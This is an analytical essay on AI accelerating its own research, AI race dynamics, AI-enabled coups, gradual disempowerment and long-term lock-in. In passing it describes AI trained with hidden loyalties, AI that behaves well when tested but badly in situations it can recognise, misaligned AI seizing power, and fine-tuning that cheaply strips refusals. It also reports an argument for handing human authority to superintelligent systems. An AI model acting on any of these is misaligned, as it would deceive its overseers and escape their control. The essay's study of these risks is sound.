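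Slow tasks cause a similar problem. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is a critique of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes about nine times faster. Even if the nine-tenths took no time at all, the job would go only ten times faster. A larger speed-up would require AI to take over the last tenth as well, which will contain the tasks that are hardest for AI.

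Training takes time too. In the idealised model with r = 1.2, the twenty-first doubling would have to arrive in about 18 days. If training a new model from scratch takes months, developers would have to find improvements that work without retraining, or train smaller models, to keep that pace.

*State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical Interconnects essay on the same scenario, raises a less technical doubt. It attributes much of the progress of 2025 to fierce industrial competition and says AI development is still a very human problem. If so, better tools would speed up only part of what drives progress.

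### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

Most of this was already in dispute in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a sharp and *local* jump, in which one project would find the right design, its AI would start improving itself, and within weeks or even hours it would be too far ahead for anyone else to matter. He thought self-improvement would either fizzle or explode, because only a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns could produce a smooth course in between. In the model, he is right in the long run, because growth is steady only if r is exactly 1. But if r is anywhere near 1, growth takes years to depart from a steady rate, so it can look smooth for a long time without fine tuning.

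Hanson observed that the gains from farming and industry, the earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy, had spread well beyond the first inventors. He expected AI to progress through many small improvements that firms would trade and copy, so one firm would rarely get far ahead. He thought change could still be fast. He considered computer emulations of human brains the most likely route to machine intelligence, and thought an economy of such minds might double in a month or less.

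Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described large language models. Hanson was right that advanced AI would need huge amounts of content and money, that several rival companies would build it, and that it would improve over years. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method would beat hand-typed facts, and that AI would arrive before brain emulation. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and decisively beat the version that had defeated a world champion. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, and Hanson replied that one board game is weak evidence about general intelligence. No small project has overtaken the rest of the world in a week. But the debate was mainly about what happens once AI does the research, and that question is still open.

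Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) put the dispute in a form people could study by asking how much more thinking you get back when you invest thinking in building better thinkers. He took human evolution as evidence that returns need not collapse, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' but far more capable. He did not claim to know the shape of the returns curve, and asked for quantitative models of it. The parameter r is one result of that request.

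### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR does not accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but AI companies give it free use of their models.

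METR's main finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

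When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check this guess because, METR writes, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material allows several plausible interpretations.

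Public data alone would suggest that progress is steady rather than accelerating. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That is more than twice the rate for models that do not reason step by step before they answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that view hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

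The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic itself had written in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a speed-up above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress,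 basing this on what it expected from future models.

### What doubled progress implies about the researchers

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and more computing power, and AI has so far sped up mainly the software. She estimates that software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

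She then accounts for the easy gains running out. Faster progress uses them up sooner, and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep the pace doubled. She guesses that after several months the necessary boost is about 10 times. She stresses that this is very uncertain, and that it means every researcher doing everything ten times faster, which is worth far more than ten times the staff.

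Her figure is close to the informal estimate of Anthropic's staff, about 12 times. That agreement is not very reassuring. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown no longer applies, but people's ability to judge their own speed may not have changed.

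Other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times in January and then about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, and if a line of code is worth as much as before, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. A reader of Kwa's post gave one reason to disagree, saying that their software product team now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

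### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured its own research in two reports. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and its sequel, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed in November.

In the first, OpenAI counted how long its AI agents ran and compared that with the hours its researchers worked. The agents' total was smaller until June, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Each researcher was also running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

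By November, OpenAI reported that agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their skills are uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts their 79% success rate at monitoring training runs with their 75% failure rate at complex coding for the systems that run finished models. The median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

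These figures mostly describe inputs. A company can quadruple its spending on agents without making four times as many discoveries. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and says computing power may also matter more. This is Amdahl's law again, and OpenAI acknowledges it despite having an incentive to play it down. The September data suggest where the bottleneck might be. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

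### A faster pace or a runaway

Even if METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, r could still be below 1. Suppose a company's software doubled in quality every year until AI took over the research, and the next doubling took six months. If r is 0.8, the three doublings after that would take 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months, and the one after those would take a full year again. The company would progress faster than it used to for more than two and a half years, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

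A year of data could not show whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. In the first year after AI takes over, there would be about 2.1 doublings if r = 1.2 and about 1.85 if r = 0.8, a difference of about 15% in average pace. METR's confidence interval for the pace is much wider, running from 1.5 to 2.8, nearly a factor of two.

People may also overestimate r because AI has not yet taken over all the research. While companies hand over more of the work each month, the pace will rise whatever r is, and this source of acceleration will stop when nothing is left to hand over. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. The simple model would apply only after that, and a clean test would still have to separate the effect of better software from that of new chips.

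Cotra thinks the reasonable default is that the speed-up will compound, because better models will speed researchers up more. She thinks naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives her view some support. But outsiders can examine this part of the assessment least, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. More data may not clear this up quickly. A newer study of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) finds that the skills AI needs for AI research are growing fast, and that it is becoming more difficult to measure them.

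The public record shows no sign of one developer pulling away. In Epoch AI's table, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. But the public record may be a poor guide, because in the METR assessment the acceleration was clearest in models that Anthropic had not released, and a widening lead would probably appear in such models first. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. If a few pages of measurements could do that, at least some of Anthropic's lead consists of things a rival could copy, and that part will last only while those things stay secret.

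## Why it is hard for anyone to stop or wait

A leader whose methods rivals can copy has to keep advancing to stay ahead, whatever the value of r. So humanity's position could be unstable even if AI research never leads to runaway progress. Companies may cut precautions to win a race, and the winner may use its lead to take more power. Destructive tools may become cheap enough for anyone to use, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them. Each of these dangers depends on particular conditions, which people have sometimes managed to change.

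### Racing with fewer precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

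When µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each have an even chance of winning if both take every precaution. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 10% risk of disaster, which reduces its chance of winning safely by the same 5 points. It gains nothing, so both teams take every precaution.

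With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team making the same cut in safety loses 2 points instead of 5 and still gains nearly 5. All five keep cutting until the safety level s reaches 0.4, where the chance of disaster is 60%. They stop there because winning is worth less when success is less likely. The general formula for teams that know nothing is s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

The model gives these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

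| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not always. If capability matters more (µ = 5), e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own strength, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

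The model assumes that precautions always cost speed, that the teams choose only once, and that nobody can inspect or punish them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose safe or unsafe development in each round, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind could all produce unsafe development, so a taste for risk was not the only cause. The players bore their own risk, whereas a disaster caused by an AI company would also harm its rivals and everyone else.

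### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate that spillover from the desire to be first. In his model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three companies kept to the same limit on the share of computing power they spend on research, the race would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

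Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and then set the pull of the prize to whatever would make companies race at that pace, so these figures do not show that real companies race this hard. But the model does allow a comparison of motives. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. Impatience gives a company a reason to refuse the delay only if it would lower the hazard by less than 0.0025. Since each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, that threshold triples to 0.0075, still far below 0.083. If companies really do race at that pace, something much stronger than these two factors must be driving them, and in the model it is the prize.

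The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. This share depends on the assumptions, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%.

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries at once. More information raises the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but that information is about how far ahead a rival is, and it doesn't remove the lead as sharing methods would. Publishing companies' progress but not their methods could therefore raise the risk.

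### Races that stopped

Some arms races have ended by agreement, but such agreements are more reliable when each side can see whether the others are complying. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, and the limits broadly held for more than a decade. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

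Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity, but a better algorithm fits on a memory stick. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy. The paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could not match today's leading companies, so an agreement among a few big developers could still slow the most advanced work for a time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project holds that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

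### When a lead becomes decisive

Racing would matter less if second place were tolerable. Bostrom calls an advantage decisive if it would let its owner take complete control of the world. That requires far more than being ahead. The leader first has to turn better software into money, weapons or influence, and has to be stronger than all the others combined if they unite against it.

Suppose the leader starts with 30% of the world's power, by some measure, and everyone else joins forces. If its power grows 20% a year faster than theirs, it overtakes them in just over four and a half years. If its power doubles every year relative to theirs, it overtakes them in about 15 months. Alliances can form in four years, but 15 months is short for governments that must first notice the danger and then learn to trust each other. Even a majority of the world's power may not be decisive, because a much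 weaker country can deter conquest with nuclear weapons.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, its soldiers were going home, and its citizens did not want another war. A country far ahead in AI might not be limited by a shortage of weapons, and its citizens' opposition to war would restrain its leaders only if they needed those citizens' cooperation.

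People who seize a state by force need others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they failed partly because officers would not storm the Russian parliament. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, this check would disappear. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state or a company could openly deploy AI that is loyal to one person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others, including the army, then adopt. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

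Each route to a coup has a weak point. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders from anyone, outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the strongest models. A plotter also has to trust the machines that replace the soldiers, and if they turn out to be disloyal, the coup may put them in charge. But these safeguards have to be in place before the attempt, because once machines have replaced most of a country's soldiers, it may be too late to check whom they obey.

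### Destructive power in many hands

Spreading AI widely makes a coup harder, but it also gives more people access to dangerous technology. Bostrom's (2019) "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the three features that define this condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99% of people strongly reject. The world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

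Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 as electricity, so energy is not what makes such weapons rare. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb needed only high explosives, a few things from a hardware store and about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide. The obstacle is getting the plutonium, and nobody knew in advance that the laws of nature would make that hard.

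A rough calculation shows why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose anyone could make such a weapon, and each year one person in 100 million tried to use it. With eight billion people, that would be 80 attempts a year. If police stopped 99% of them, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 55%. To bring that chance down to 1%, police would have to stop 7,999 of every 8,000 attempts.

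Most AI safety work aims at systems that do what their makers intend. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this would not remove the danger, because the danger comes from the power that superintelligence confers, whoever holds it. A system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases also has enough to cause them. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and open-source groups may set different limits, and removing refusals costs little. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that alignment work can raise the risk, because it makes AI a better product and so speeds up its development.

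That last step is the weakest. Whether alignment raises the total risk depends on how much it speeds things up and how much danger it removes, and Nielsen measures neither. The argument about spreading power does not rely on that step.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that safety and capability usually develop together. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, and the non-proliferation treaty has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers below ten. Recently, scientists trying to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed copies of normal ones, publicly gave up the work and warned that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. So people can choose not to develop a technology even when they know how to pursue it. But few researchers worked on mirror bacteria, no large industry depended on the result, and fissile material is scarce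 and traceable. None of these conditions holds for knowledge that anyone can copy. The reply also depends on the danger growing slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and Nielsen points to Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

It is an open question whether we live in a vulnerable world. Nielsen agrees, and calls the rival view, that ruinous technologies of this kind are extremely unlikely, the Friendly World Hypothesis. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the apocalypse, had trained scientists and made a large amount of sarin, yet killed only dozens of people. So the intent to destroy exists but has been limited by a lack of competence, and cheap expert help would weaken that limit first.

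### A ruler under pressure

Better policing would protect against lone attackers, but the surveillance it relies on would also help a government make itself impossible to remove. *The Buckling World Hypothesis* (2023) compares this double danger to a plastic ruler squeezed from both ends. Under light pressure, the ruler stays straight and springs back if you nudge the middle. Past a critical load, it bows up or down and stays bent.

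The critical load for a ruler whose ends are free to turn is

P_c = π²EI/L²

where L is its length, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on width and on the cube of thickness. For a ruler 30 cm long, 3 cm wide and 2 mm thick, with E = 3 gigapascals, this comes to about 6.6 newtons, the weight of 670 grams. One per cent above that load, a perfectly straight ruler settles into a bow of about 27 mm. The pressure has risen smoothly all along, but the straight position has changed from stable to unstable. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, because one stable position splits into two with an unstable one between them.

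In the essay, technology corresponds to the load and the power of the state to the bend. At modest levels of technology, tyrants cannot watch everyone and rebels cannot easily destroy a state, so state power returns to a middle level. Beyond a threshold, states either take total control or lose it altogether. This analogy fits Yudkowsky's account, in which a stable position gradually becomes unstable, better than his own analogy of a pen.

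A reader of *The Buckling World Hypothesis* correctly objected that real rulers bend a little under any force. This makes the analogy more useful, because it suggests a warning sign. If a ruler starts with a slight bow, a load P multiplies that bow by about 1/(1 − P/P_c), where P_c is the critical load. The factor is 2 at half the critical load and 10 at nine-tenths of it. In the simplest equation for such a system, the time it takes to recover from a nudge grows by the same factor. A society should therefore recover from shocks more and more slowly as it nears its threshold, and researchers could look for this slowing. The essay includes no such measurements, so it doesn't show how close the threshold is.

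The threshold can also move. Doubling the ruler's thickness multiplies the load at which it buckles by eight, and holding its midpoint in place multiplies that load by four. Courts, free elections, vaccines and secure software might similarly raise a society's threshold. The essay acknowledges that its model may be too deterministic, and the comparison with the pen has the same weakness.

### Losing influence a little at a time

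People could also lose control without any coup, attack or sudden jump in capability. In a 2025 conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and argue that it is an existential risk.

This argument starts from the reasons governments, markets and cultures serve people. People vote and choose what to buy, but these institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each role, companies and states that keep people in their decisions fall behind those that do not. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less need to please its citizens. Losses in one area then weaken resistance in the others. Wealth that people no longer control can buy political influence, and AI-made culture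 can make the change look natural. Even if no AI plans it, people end up with too little power to reverse the process, and perhaps too few resources to live on.

Tom Davidson criticised the argument in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would vanish, but argues that people would still own the capital and receive the income from it. If AIs did earn wages, people could tax them. Because ownership is so unequal, he expects power to become dangerously concentrated, but still in human hands. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies could lose power if they had truthful superintelligent advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from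 misaligned AI.

Much depends on how strong the competition is, which Davidson complains the paper never specifies. Suppose that 1% of the world's wealth is run purely for growth, with no regard for anyone's interests, and that the other 99% grows more slowly because it serves people. If the growth rates differ by 2 percentage points a year, the indifferent part takes about 230 years to reach half of all wealth. At 10 points it takes 46 years, and at 30 points about 15. People would have time to notice and change the rules if this took centuries, but they might not if it took 15 years, especially if many of them were getting richer in the meantime.

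Davidson also questions whether the scenario could last, because it needs AI that is misaligned enough to neglect people but not enough to seize power. Systems good enough to help align their successors should make each generation better than the last, while worse systems may end up seeking power openly. Either way, the world would move away from the slow decline. Yet he finds the strongest version of the scenario he can build more convincing than he expected. In that version, about twenty companies and several blocs of countries compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Engineers know how to make honest AI, but too few people want it.

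Another objection, from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that every feedback in such scenarios makes matters worse, as if people would slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a military technology opening a door, which people then decide whether to go through. There are signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the building of a data centre in their community. But people can oppose a nearby data centre and still rely on AI at work every day, and that reliance drives the scenario. Jedlička does not expect resistance to bring calm, since he thinks fear of what AI will do may cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

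### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should willingly hand decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The argument starts with self-driving cars, since people have good reason to stop driving once the figures show that machines drive more safely. Similar reasoning would apply to curing diseases and preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

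Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The news site Axios stood by the story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, including one that society would want to turn life-critical cases over to AI. Mills records that he had also said people should in many cases stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

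Davidson doesn't fully side with either camp. He thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI that is truly aligned, because people are selfish and often incompetent. The decision therefore depends on knowing whether the AI is aligned, and a good safety record at driving is weak evidence that a system would govern well.

Amodei's line is clear enough for a car. It is less clear for a ministry in which AI gathers the evidence, drafts the law and advises the minister how to vote. Each of those is a task, and the minister is still human, but a long series of such tasks is enough for gradual disempowerment. The hardest case is writing software, which Amodei lists among the work that AI might do from start to finish. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. Yet Amodei also warns that AI could outrun human control if it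 builds its own successors with too little supervision.

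## Would the end states last?

Sceptics object that the results of the transition will not last, since nearly every political arrangement in history has eventually ended. A society that hands its decisions to machines might later take them back, and people might overthrow a dictator who used AI to seize power. The philosopher William MacAskill replies, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot.

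Whether civilization will settle into a lasting state, as a ball settles on a roulette wheel, depends on what has kept it changing and whether those causes will stop. The answer differs between the possible end states: extinction, a single world power with fixed values, rule by misaligned AI, a division of space among several powers, and endless competition.

### Extinction

Human extinction would be permanent, but another civilization might eventually take humanity's place. If humans die out and most other mammals survive, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species will build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none does, he gives roughly even odds that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply at most about a one in four chance that no civilization will replace ours.

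Both are guesses, and the first looks generous, since only one species has built cities in more than half a billion years of animal life. But the guesses still create a problem for people who think extinction is the only outcome we can permanently influence. To say how bad extinction would be in the long run, they need a view about how our replacements would compare with us, which is the kind of long-range judgement they consider hopeless in other cases.

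### Why regimes have fallen

The fullest case that a political order could last is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The order it has in mind is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. The paper argues that AGI would make three things possible:

- preserving complicated goals without losing any detail;
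- building institutions that pursue those goals competently and faithfully;
- protecting such an institution for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

Past regimes lacked these abilities, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman review what brought them down. Some fell to outsiders, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns but adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth.

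Leaders also grow old and die. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, so most must lose power in other ways. An AI would not age, and copies in many places would make it very hard to assassinate.

New technology has changed what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when nearly all feasible major technologies exist. It might stop mattering earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

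Rebels win when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are stronger. Loyal machines would neither join the rebels nor stand aside, and a regime could build many of them.

If technology can remove the causes of past instability, that instability is weak evidence about the future. But to last, a regime would have to remove all of those causes at once, because one with immortal leaders and loyal robots could still lose a war.

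### Copies and errors

An institution that lasts a million years needs a way to preserve its purpose. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a whole-brain emulation (a software copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.

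Hardware makes mistakes, so the institution would keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any that disagreed with the majority. Suppose each copy has a chance p of having gone wrong by the time of the comparison, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two are:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, this comes to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must fail, so the chance drops to about 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of an error that affects every copy, such as a flaw in the software they all run.

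| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, independent errors only | Same, with a 0.1% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Extra copies protect against independent errors but not shared ones, even over long periods. If the institution compares and repairs its copies once a year, nine copies keep the total risk over a million years to about 1.2%. Seventeen copies, fewer than twice as many, keep it to about 2% over a trillion years, which is a million times as long. But if a shared error has a one in a million chance of happening each year, there is a 63% chance of at least one in a million years, however many copies there are.

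*AGI and Lock-in* states this assumption and gives the example of a meteor, which hits every bit in a computer at once. It proposes spreading the copies across the Earth and later across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. This protects against meteors, but it doesn't help if the founders described their goal badly or if some argument persuades every copy to abandon it, because identical minds tend to fail in the same ways.

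### Staying loyal while learning

Error correction can protect stored data from accidental damage, but it can't prevent changes that come from a mind working as it should. An AI that governs anything has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. Its goals are also defined using concepts, which learning can change. An AI whose job is to protect democracy may come to understand societies in quite different terms, making it unclear what its old goal requires.

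Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several remedies. The institution could often reset its AIs to a state it has tested. If an AI had to think about a research problem for years, copies of it that had spent far less time on the problem could supervise it, and every design would need their approval. For an important or novel decision, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. MacAskill compares consulting these fresh copies to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

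A copy of the original AI woken after a thousand years would not know the world around it, and whoever chose what to tell it would have some power over its verdict. The paper suggests that copies could help decide what other copies are told, but concedes that the choice may still be somewhat arbitrary.

Testing could also miss an AI that behaves well in every situation its testers can create but badly in one that it can recognise and they can't create, such as being shown the factors of an enormous number. Supervisors would have to step in whenever something so unusual appeared, or inspect the AI's internal computations. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could eventually build it.

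If all this failed, the institution could avoid whatever unsettled its AIs by forbidding certain arguments, then philosophy in general, and finally all technological progress. That would probably keep its values fixed, so a society that gave up inquiry would be the easiest to make permanent. The paper also allows that careful reflection might lead every mind to much the same conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep their differences.

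None of the remedies works unless someone can first build AI that shares the institution's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies do, because it would need only human-level AI and, with no rivals, could use slow and expensive methods. The AI's goals would often need to match the institution's only approximately. For example, an AI that stops people from using weapons of mass destruction need not treat every borderline case as its makers would have.

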